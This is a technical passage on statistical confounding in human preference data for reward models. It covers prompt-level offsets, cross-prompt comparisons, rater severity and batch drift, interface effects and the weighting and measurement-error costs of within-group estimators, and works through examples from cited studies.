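The sum on the right measures errors in the differences between answers. It is the loss for a fixed-effects model with one constant per prompt. The term (r̄ − h̄)² measures the error in the prompt's average, and the experiment compared three versions of it:

- Correct averages: the loss uses the prompt's own average rating.
- Permuted averages: the loss uses an average taken from another prompt, chosen by shuffling.
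- Omitted averages: the loss leaves out this term.

They trained language models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated answers. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested the models on 1,123 other prompts.

| Version | Rating of kept answers, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Rating of kept answers, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
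| Correct averages | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Permuted averages | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| Omitted averages | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

The omitted-average models were the best at choosing between two answers to one prompt, but the answers they kept from the whole pool had lower ratings than those kept by the correct-average models. At 1.7 billion parameters, the gap was 0.118 points, with a 95% interval from 0.072 to 0.160 and the same sign for every seed. Random selection would have given an average rating of 2.850, and using the correct averages raised the gain over that baseline by almost a third. A developer who chose between these models by pair accuracy would have picked the worse one for filtering.

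A second experiment used 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and included Bradley–Terry training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct-average model kept answers rated 0.180 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model did, and 0.060 points higher than the omitted-average model did. This comparison is harder to interpret because the correct-average model was also the most accurate within prompts, so better ranking could account for part of its advantage.

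Correct averages can also contain rater effects. If severe raters handled most of the coding prompts, a model trained to match the averages would give coding answers scores that are too low. If the same raters supplied the test ratings, this error would even raise U_q. Unless the developer also adjusts for the raters, learning the averages from human ratings replaces an undetermined offset with one that may be confounded.

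#### Subtracting each prompt's average score

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested correcting for difficulty after training. For each of HelpSteer's 378 validation prompts with four rated answers, they generated 12 more answers with two small language models and subtracted the average reward of those 12 from the scores of the rated answers. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the answers in the top 30% across prompts.

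| Reward model | Kept answers replaced | Average rating of answers added | Average rating of answers removed | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| URM (8B) | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
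| DPA (Mistral, 7B) | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

The change equals the share of answers replaced times the difference in ratings, added answers minus removed ones. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. All six models lost quality at every retention level from 10% to 70%. Two commercial language models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.098 and 0.215 points.

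After the subtraction, the score measures how much better an answer is than a small model's answers to the same prompt, rather than how good it is overall. A mediocre answer to a hard prompt can score well because the small models did badly. Between 28 and 91 of the 454 places in the selected set moved to the one-third of prompts with the worst-rated answers.

Rater severity cannot explain all of these losses, because some occurred on IFEval, where software checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions. Subtracting the averages lowered the share of kept answers that passed by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points across the six models. On a set of news summaries labelled by how much key content they covered, average coverage fell for five of the six models, though only four of the declines were clearly different from zero.

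Most of the remaining room for improvement was also in how many answers the models selected for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the best possible selection that keeps each model's ranking within prompts but can take any number of answers per prompt. It scored 0.36 to 0.48 points higher than the models' own selections. Correcting the rankings as well would have added no more than 0.055 points. These figures overstate what a better model could achieve, because HelpSteer has only one rating per answer and the calculation treats ratings that are high by chance as real quality.

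A higher average rating may not make a better training set. Filtering by raw score favours prompts that already draw good answers, whereas a developer might want to train the chatbot on hard ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained chatbots on data filtered with raw scores and on data filtered after the subtraction, and detected no difference between the chatbots. The test was weak, because the language models that judged the chatbots gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for at most 27% of prompts.

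### High agreement overall and poor choices within a prompt

Differences in average score between prompts can make a scorer look better at choosing among answers to the same prompt than it is. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

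About 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts. Agreement within prompts therefore contributes only about √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06 to the overall correlation. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better answers.

Choosing among the four answers by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. This weakness came partly from coarse scoring, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%. That test included 500 pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which somewhat inflated the results.

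The four answers all came from Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. The answers to many prompts were therefore probably close in quality, which would lower the variation within prompts and make the best answer harder to pick. The result doesn't conflict with Poolwise, because a model that ranks prompts well can be useful for filtering a large pool and still be poor at choosing one answer. The omitted-average models were instead weak at filtering.

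### Training for a single scale

Pointwise training is one way to determine the offsets, because a regression loss penalises a prompt's average score for being too high or too low. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *WildReward* so that developers could reject bad answers with a single threshold. They had a language model read conversations between users and chatbots and infer how satisfied the user was with each answer from the user's next message. They sorted 186,000 answers into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained a reward model to predict the level.

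To test the scale, they drew 948 answers from conversations held out of training and calculated how often an answer the user liked scored higher than one the user disliked, even when the two answered different prompts. WildReward did substantially better on this measure than several Bradley–Terry models, but some of its advantage may come from having been trained on the same kind of user feedback that supplied the test labels. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used WildReward to select HelpSteer answers, the selected answers had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the six models in the table above.

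These users wrote their own prompts, so a low average score for some kind of prompt could reflect either worse answers or more demanding users, and a single scale would combine the two.

A threshold chosen on one dataset can also fail on another. For five of the six models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a threshold chosen to accept 30% of answers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts accepted 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2.

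### Asking raters to compare answers to different prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose showing raters two prompts, each with one response, and asking which response is better for its prompt. The probability is then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x1, y1) − r(x2, y2)).

Adding c(x) to the reward now changes this probability unless c(x1) = c(x2). If enough comparisons link the prompts, directly or in a chain, they determine the offsets up to one overall constant. The same rater still judges both responses, so rater leniency cancels as before.

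Sun and colleagues' main argument for the proposal is that raters would make fewer mistakes. They assume that every response has a true quality on one scale shared by all prompts, and that a rater is more likely to choose correctly when the gap in quality is larger. Two responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, while responses to different prompts usually differ more.

Their theorem states that random cross-prompt pairs receive correct labels at least as often, on average, as random same-prompt pairs. It requires three further conditions:

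- The quality of responses to each prompt follows a symmetric distribution with a single peak.
- These distributions have the same shape for all prompts and differ only in their centre and spread.
- The chance of a correct choice rises smoothly with the gap, but each further increase in the gap helps less.

For example, suppose the chance of a correct choice is σ(gap) and quality within each prompt is normally distributed with variance 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that raters would label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' averages were also normally distributed, with variance 3, the total variance would be 4, and the same calculation would give 77.8% for cross-prompt pairs.

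All of that improvement comes from differences between prompts. A rater who prefers a correct unit conversion to a failed proof has chosen correctly, but the choice reveals little about what makes one proof better than another. In a follow-up, *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) point out that the information in a comparison depends on how much the responses' features differ and, for a given difference, is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the observed winner. A choice that raters make 95% of the time then carries about a fifth as much information as an even one, so more accurate labels are not always more useful.

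The proposal nevertheless worked well in simulations. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons of responses from six language models, then used them to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Models trained on cross-prompt pairs generally chose better responses than models trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were close in quality, and largely disappeared when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses. Randomly drawn pairs resembled the close ones. Shen and his co-authors also found that cross-prompt comparisons usually made labelling more efficient, with several methods of choosing which pairs to label.

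In both studies, the researchers generated the labels for these comparisons from an existing reward model's scores instead of using human raters. The simulated rater therefore applied one scale to every prompt, and its chance of error depended only on the gap between the two scores. Human raters may not judge this way. One might prefer a perfect answer to an easy question, another might give credit for a decent attempt at a hard one, and a third might prefer the more interesting topic.

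Such reactions would bring back the confounding that same-prompt comparisons remove. Write d(x) for the advantage that raters give a response because of its prompt, apart from its quality. The probability becomes

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x1, y1) + d(x1) − r(x2, y2) − d(x2)).

If the prompts are the same, d cancels. Now suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and that all the answers are equally good for their prompts. 80% of answers to easy prompts are short, compared with 20% of answers to hard ones. Raters give answers to easy prompts an advantage of 1 over answers to hard ones. A developer draws one short and one long answer at random.

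| Short answer's prompt | Long answer's prompt | Share of pairs | Short answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 64% | 73% |
| Easy | Easy | 16% | 50% |
| Hard | Hard | 16% | 50% |
| Hard | Easy | 4% | 27% |

Overall, raters choose the short answer about 64% of the time, although length has no effect on their judgement. A Bradley–Terry model that used only length would score short answers higher by about 0.57. In same-prompt pairs, raters would choose the short answer half the time, and the model would give length no weight.

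A reward model that takes the prompts as input could instead attribute the preference to their difficulty, provided the data contain enough short answers to hard prompts and long answers to easy ones. Adding same-prompt pairs to the training data would also help, because they show the effect of length without the effect of difficulty. A developer who wants only larger gaps in quality could get them without varying difficulty by pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's response to the same prompt, although the raters' choices would then also reflect the two models' styles.

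## Batches, interface changes and drift over time

Companies usually collect human judgements over weeks or months, and several conditions can change when a new batch begins:

- The rater pool, when a vendor hires new people or a dataset recruits another wave of participants, as Community Alignment did.
- The instructions, including any feedback that raters receive on their work.
- The interface, including the wording of the question, the rating scale and the number of responses on the screen.
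- The source of the prompts.
- The models that generate the responses.

Annotators, prompts and the models writing the responses often change together from batch to batch. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, during which the annotators, the share of multi-turn conversations and the response models all changed. Over the same period, annotators became much more likely to call one response only negligibly better than the other, or to say they were unsure. This may be because better models produced responses closer in quality, but newer annotators or longer conversations could also explain it.

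Meta collected preference data for Llama 3 in six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It gave annotators feedback and made the prompts more complex as the model improved. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the data collected so far.

People's standards can also change as the responses improve. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators compared videos of a robot folding shorts and judged them on several criteria. As the robot got better, their judgements shifted from the rough quality of the fold towards wrinkles and final alignment.

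A batch label shows that conditions changed but not how much each change affected the scores. Suppose a new batch brings new instructions and a new interface, and responses of equal quality score 0.4 points higher than before. The instructions may have caused the whole rise, or the interface may have raised scores by 0.6 while the instructions lowered them by 0.2. A fixed effect for the batch would be 0.4 in both cases. A third batch with the new instructions and the old interface would separate the two effects if they are additive and nothing else changed.

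Comparing responses in pairs does not remove the effect of a change in standards. Suppose a project's raters start with simple prompts and instructions to reward detail, then move to complex prompts and instructions to reward concision. Like the models trained on HH-RLHF, the reward model may learn a separate standard for each type of prompt. It would then prefer detailed answers to simple questions and concise answers to complex ones, although no instruction called for that difference.

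### Linking raters and batches

For pointwise ratings, a simple model is

score = θ_t + γ_r + error,

where θ_t is the effect of batch t and γ_r is the leniency of rater r. Like the Rasch model, it gives each rater a single severity, but it applies to the scores themselves instead of log odds. The batch effect combines the quality of the responses with anything else that moves all raters' scores in that batch.

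The table shows average scores from two raters, each of whom worked on two of three batches.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 3.0 | 3.4 | none |
| Rater B | none | 2.6 | 2.9 |

If each rater scored half of batch 2, the raw batch averages are 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9, a slight decline. But A's scores rose by 0.4 between batches 1 and 2, and B's rose by 0.3 between batches 2 and 3, so the batch effect rose by 0.7 in total. The raw averages don't show this rise because B, who scored 0.8 lower than A in batch 2, gradually replaced A.

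Without B's scores for batch 2, we could not detect this rise. B would have scored only batch 3, which nobody else scored, so the data would determine only the sum θ_3 + γ_B = 2.9. Batch 3 might be 0.3 better than batch 2 with B 0.8 harsher than A, or 0.5 worse with B exactly as lenient as A. More scores from B on batch 3 would not distinguish these cases.

A third rater could link A and B even if they never shared a batch. Suppose rater C's scores average 3.2 in batch 2 and 3.5 in batch 3. C is then 0.2 harsher than A, and B is 0.6 harsher than C, so B is again 0.8 harsher than A. A design is connected when such chains link every rater and every batch. Each link adds sampling error, so a long chain of raters who shared only a few batches gives an imprecise estimate.

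In 1999, the economists John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis used the same idea to separate the effects of workers and employers on wages. Workers who change jobs link employers, just as raters who work on several batches link batches.

The estimates also assume that, within each batch, response quality is unrelated to which rater receives the response, because a rater who receives worse responses will look severe. They also assume that each rater's severity stays constant, because a rater who grows stricter will make later batches look worse.

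### A new reviewer who hid an improvement

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) applied this model to ratings of Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They used a nine-part checklist that included latency, audio quality and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito averaged the share of items passed in each part and expressed the result in standard deviations. The ratings were for evaluating a deployed agent, not for training a reward model.

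Reviewer A worked on every batch and was the only reviewer until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch.

B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's within the same batches. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The raw scores were flat over the five months, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations per month. After adjustment for the reviewers, the trend was 0.102 per month, and the smoothed batch effects rose by 0.53 in total.

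In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. The adjusted score had risen by 0.48 since 9 May, when A still worked alone, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. If micro1 had trained a reward model by regression on the raw scores, the training would have done little to raise the model's scores for the later interviews.

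How much harsher B was than A depended on what they were rating. B was harsher by 1.40 standard deviations on latency but only 0.13 on conversation structure, and B reported critical failures less often than A did. The reviewers largely agreed on events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. A single correction of 0.79 would be too small for latency and too large for conversation structure.

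#### Constant severity

In all nine batches that both reviewers scored, B was harsher than A, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations. A statistical test rejected an exactly constant gap (p = 0.015), but the gap showed no trend, so treating it as constant is a reasonable approximation over several months, though not for judging a single batch. A's scores alone rose by 0.124 standard deviations per month, an estimate that needs no correction for B. The data would look the same whether the agent had improved or both reviewers had become more generous over time.

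#### Comparable recordings

Zhang and Esposito also treat the rise in A's scores as an indirect check on how the recordings were divided, but this check is weak. A's scores would have risen even without any improvement in the agent if B had taken the worse recordings from May onwards and left A with better ones. That seems unlikely, because worse recordings should contain more critical failures and B reported fewer. The recordings include no information about the job or the candidate's device that would allow a direct check.

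The people the agent interviewed changed too. Software roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August. The batch effects include any influence these changes had on the scores. Customer support complaints about interviews fell by about 10% per month relative to complaints about technical issues, which suggests that the improvement was real. The number of interview complaints did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled.

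The largest jump in the adjusted score, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the last logged update to the production system. An unlogged change, a delayed effect of that update or a different mix of candidates could explain it. A developer's list of what changed between batches may also be incomplete.

### Changing the screen or the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different versions of a task to test how much the collection method itself affects judgements. Participants compared short drives in a delivery game, where each move lost one point, a coin earned one point and reaching the destination earned 50. They learned these values beforehand, so the experimenters could change how people compared the drives without changing what the drives were worth.

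Two natural ways to compare driving clips are to count the points earned in each and to judge the driver's decisions. The second favours a drive towards the destination over one that collects a coin and ends up further away. The researchers tried to steer people towards each standard and checked whether their choices fitted it better than a control group's did.

| Change | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging decisions |
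|---|---|---|---|
| Show each drive's result under the standard | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use the standard | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in one game, test them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Displaying a number changed people's choices, even though the researchers never told them to use it. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small but statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to steer people towards one standard significantly moved them towards another.

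Because assignment was random, the interface and the training probably caused these shifts. The evidence for the smaller effects is weaker than the significance tests imply, because the tests treated individual choices as the units even though only nine or ten people in each group made them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standards they studied largely coincide when people judge single chatbot responses, so the experiments don't measure how large such effects are in ordinary reward model data.

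*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues from decades of behavioural research that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in their surroundings. If so, labels collected before and after a change to the question or interface may record different preferences, rather than the same preferences with different amounts of error.

### Ratings, pairs and sets of four

Earlier work on chatbots found that the format in which raters give feedback also matters. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human ratings of individual answers and, independently, direct comparisons of the same answers, then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison.

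| Result for 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats agreed | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ties account for most of the disagreement between the two formats. Where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of pairs. Some of this disagreement is ordinary disagreement between people, since even within the comparison format, one annotator matched the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on one side as half a match.

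Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 answers. They measured how often the chosen answers beat a reference model's. When people judged by direct comparison, the comparison-trained model improved this win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model. A developer who switched from ratings to comparisons partway through a project, and tested only with comparisons, could therefore underestimate the quality of the earlier data.

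The number of responses shown to annotators can affect a reward model even if their preferences don't change. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also played the annotators, instructed to prefer concise answers 30% of the time and informative ones 70%.

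When simulated annotators chose between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher. The researchers then offered four answers at a time, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from about 70% to below 50%.

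The standard formula for a choice among several responses explains the reversal:

P(choose response i) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j).

With one answer from each model, GPT-3.5 gets 30% of the votes and GPT-4 gets 70%, so GPT-3.5's score relative to GPT-4's is log(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, each GPT-4 answer gets about 23.3%, and GPT-3.5's relative score rises to log(0.30/0.233) = 0.25. The formula assumes that an added option takes votes from all the others in proportion to their popularity, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Here, each extra GPT-4 answer took votes only from the other GPT-4 answers.

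Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might be more robust. But the usual conversion, which pairs the chosen answer with each rejected one, has the same bias in this example. In 100 choices, GPT-3.5's 30 wins produce 90 pairs in which it beats GPT-4, while GPT-4's 70 wins produce 70 pairs in which it beats GPT-3.5. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those pairs would score GPT-3.5 higher by log(90/70), again 0.25. Asking annotators to compare one answer from each system would avoid the problem, and so would showing sets without near-duplicates.

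The experiment used one question and simulated annotators, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in real data. It does show that a developer can't assume labels from sets of two and sets of four are interchangeable.

### Raters whose judgement changes

A person may judge differently after six hours of work, or after a month of reading distressing material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under such strain might favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper presents no direct evidence for this hypothesis. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, rather than from people who compare chatbot responses.

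Its model is simple. Suppose raters normally choose a response with probability p_0, and strain adds δ to that probability in a fraction f of judgements. The overall probability is then

p = p_0 + fδ.

With p_0 = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the favoured response's win rate rises from 50% to 53%. A Bradley–Terry model would raise that response's relative score by log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. RLHF can magnify this shift. If training reaches the optimum of the usual objective, the odds of producing the favoured response are multiplied by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ = 0.1, that factor is about 3.3. The values of f, δ and λ are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or δ in preference data.

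Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If raters work in groups of n and judgements within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, fδ, but makes it harder to measure.

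The paper proposes looking for signs of strain in data that companies may already have. Timestamps show session lengths and breaks, and the topics of recent prompts indicate how much distressing material a rater has seen. If the hypothesis is right, raters should prefer validating responses more as their exposure increases. If their choices remain stable after accounting for topic, response model and instructions, the hypothesis loses support. But an association with exposure would not prove that strain caused the change, because raters who receive more distressing prompts may differ in other ways.

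Outsiders rarely have such records, so the planned pilot study examines chatbots instead. It would sample five answers to each of 200 prompts from three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, and measure features such as how soon an answer offers validation. The prompts cover trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. The pilot is meant to test whether these measurements are reliable and distinguish between kinds of prompt. It cannot test whether strained raters caused any pattern, and GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the new comparisons in Tulu's preference training.

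A controlled experiment would be more informative. A company could randomly assign raters to a block of either distressing or neutral prompts, then have everyone judge the same pairs. The paper notes that such studies would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

### Measuring the effect of an interface change

The same approach works for changes a company makes deliberately. It needs anchor items, which are prompts and responses that raters judge both before and after the change. Because the text is identical, a difference in the anchors' scores must come from the raters or their working conditions, not from better responses. Anchors alone cannot separate the effects of a new interface from those of gradual drift, so the company should also randomly assign some raters to keep the old interface for a while.

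The table gives invented average scores from such an experiment. All raters use the old interface in the first month, and half switch to the new one in the second month, when responses from a new model also arrive.

| | Anchors, month 1 | Anchors, month 2 | New responses, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old interface | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Switch to the new interface | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

In the second month, the anchors score 0.3 points higher on the new interface than on the old one, which is the effect of the interface. On the old interface, their score fell by 0.1 from the first month to the second, so raters became slightly stricter. The new responses score 0.4 points higher than the anchors on both interfaces. If the company had switched everyone at once and used no anchors, it would have seen only a rise from 3.4 to 4.0. That rise of 0.6 combines 0.4 from better responses, 0.3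 from the interface and −0.1 from drift.

The company could separate the effects of new instructions and a new interface by randomising each independently across raters, which creates four groups. Comparing all raters who have the new instructions with all who have the old ones gives the effect of the instructions, averaged over the two interfaces. The company could also use the four groups to check whether the instructions work differently on the new interface.

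#### Staggered rollouts

A company that wants everyone on the new interface eventually can switch groups of raters in a random order.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Old | New | New | New |
| Group 2 | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group 3 | Old | Old | Old | New |

In weeks 2 and 3, both interfaces are in use, so drift that affects everyone cancels when groups are compared. The analyst should compare each newly switched group with raters who are still on the old interface. Suppose the new interface adds 0.2 points in a rater's first week and 0.4 from the second week on. Between weeks 2 and 3, group 2's scores rise by 0.2 because it has just switched, but group 1's also rise by 0.2 as its raters gain practice. Comparing these changes would suggest that the interface has no effect. A regression with one constant per group, one per week and a single effect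 for the interface relies partly on such comparisons.

#### Choosing anchors and raters

For pairwise data, the anchors should be pairs that differ in the feature the developer is worried about. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time on the old interface and 50% on the new one. The new interface has then removed a length preference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

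The precision of a comparison between groups depends on the number of raters as well as the number of judgements. If each group has 20 raters who score 20 anchors each, and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between groups would be √(2/400) = 0.07 if all the scores were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between scores from the same rater, it becomes 0.12. Using 40 raters per group with 10 anchors each would reduce it to about 0.10 for the same number of scores.

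Raters may recognise an anchor and repeat their earlier answer, which would hide drift. Giving each rater different anchors from a common pool avoids this, as long as random assignment keeps the sets comparable. Old anchors also become less representative as prompts get harder and models improve. A company can replace a few anchors in each batch and keep the rest, so that successive sets overlap.

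## What comparing only within groups costs

Comparing only within groups discards every difference between groups, including differences that are good evidence. It also gives some raters much more influence than others and magnifies errors in measuring the responses. In some datasets, these problems do more harm than the confounding that the comparison removes.

### Strata without variation

If a rater saw only long answers, we can't tell from their scores whether they prefer long answers. The within estimator subtracts the rater's average answer length from the length of each answer, which gives zero every time, so this rater's scores drop out. The estimate then describes only the raters who saw both long and short answers.

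Economists face this problem when they compare siblings. *Selection into Identification in Fixed Effects Models, with Application to Head Start* (Miller, Shenhav and Grosz, 2023) re-examined whether Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children, made white children more likely to attend college. A model with one constant per family gave an estimated increase of 12 percentage points. That estimate came entirely from the 213 children, 7% of the 2,986 in the sample, whose families had sent some children to Head Start and not others.

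Their families were unusual. If each of n children attends with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a family includes both attenders and non-attenders is

1 − (1 − p)^n − p^n.

This chance rises with n, so large families were overrepresented. They also had the largest estimated effects, at 35 points in families with five or more children and −13 in families with two. When Miller and colleagues reweighted the families to resemble those of typical participants, the estimate fell to 2.1 points, with a standard error of 5.9. This correction assumes that families with the same recorded characteristics would show the same effect, whether or not they had variation.

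Comparing answers within prompts selects prompts in a similar way. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether people like tables. Nearly every answer to a request to compare four phones contains a table, and hardly any poem does. The comparison therefore relies mostly on prompts where some answers have tables and others don't, and people's preferences on those prompts may not carry over to phone comparisons or poems.

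The number of answers per prompt also matters. If each answer has a 20% chance of containing a table, two answers will include one with a table and one without 32% of the time, while ten answers will include both kinds 89% of the time. A prompt with one answer contributes nothing, just as children without siblings drop out of sibling studies. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* discusses this restriction.

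Accept-or-reject labels leave even fewer usable pairs, because the conditional method that Dano and colleagues describe needs pairs that differ in both the label and the feature. If 40% of pairs have exactly one accepted answer, and this is unrelated to tables, only 0.32 × 0.40 = 13% of pairs remain.

### Unequal weights

Among the strata that remain, raters who saw answers that varied more in the feature have more influence on the within estimator. The economist Joshua Angrist showed in 1998 that if a feature is either present or absent, each stratum's weight is its number of judgements times p(1 − p), where p is the share of its responses with the feature. A rater who sees the feature half the time gets a weight of 0.25 per judgement, while one who sees it 5% of the time gets 0.0475, about a fifth as much.

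Suppose two raters with these shares do equal amounts of work. The first scores answers with the feature 0.7 points higher, and the second scores them 0.1 points higher. Their average preference is 0.4, but the estimate is

(0.25 × 0.7 + 0.0475 × 0.1) / (0.25 + 0.0475) = 0.60.

Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, argue that such weights arise because the model wrongly assumes the effect is the same for everyone. One of their remedies is to estimate the effect separately in each stratum, then average the estimates using weights the analyst chooses. This gives 0.4 in the example, but the estimate is less precise. If each rater scores 100 answers and the random error has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.25, because the second rater saw only five answers with the feature.

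A developer who controls the assignment can avoid the choice by making the feature equally common in every stratum. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) proves that each stratum's weight is then proportional to its size. But reweighting can't recover the preferences of raters who saw only one kind of answer, and in the Head Start data, losing the strata where the feature didn't vary mattered more than weighting the rest unequally.

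How much the weights matter depends on how much tastes differ. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated the spread of tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Making a response one standard deviation longer raised its utility for the average user by 0.39 on the log-odds scale. This effect had a standard deviation of 0.30 across users, so about 9% preferred shorter answers. A user with average tastes would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users preferred the one without.

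These differences remain even though each vote compared two answers to the same prompt. Fradkin and colleagues treated votes by the same user as independent, so some of the estimated spread may come from people whose tastes change from one request to the next.

### Errors in measuring a feature

An analyst can count words exactly but may need a language model to judge whether an answer is accurate or flattering. Random errors in the model's labels make a feature's effect look smaller. Comparing within pairs usually makes this worse, because subtracting one answer's measurement from the other's removes any real quality they share but doesn't cancel their errors if those are independent.

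Let e be the share of the measured feature's variance that is error, and r the correlation between the measured values for the two answers in a pair. If the total variance is 1, the difference between the answers has a variance of 2(1 − r), of which 2e is error. The formula that Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, derived for pairs then gives

share of the true effect kept, pooled = 1 − e

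share of the true effect kept, within pairs = 1 − e / (1 − r).

With an error share of 10% and a correlation of 0.8, the within-pair estimate keeps 50% of the true effect, while a pooled estimate without confounding keeps 90%. At a correlation of 0.9, the within-pair estimate would keep none of the effect, because the two answers' true values would be identical and any measured difference between them would be error.

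In *Familial confounding or measurement error?* (2024), Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues simulated sibling data with a real effect and no confounding. When 40% of the variance was measurement error and siblings' measured values had a correlation of 0.6, the sibling comparison gave an estimated effect of zero.

An analyst could easily mistake this shrinkage for evidence of confounding. In another of the simulations, with an error share of 30%, a correlation of 0.4 and a sample size of 2,000, about 90% of samples showed a statistically significant sign of family confounding, even though there was none. Likewise, accuracy could appear to matter less within prompts than across them only because it is poorly measured. The problem is smaller if a language model makes the same mistake about both answers, because part of the error cancels.

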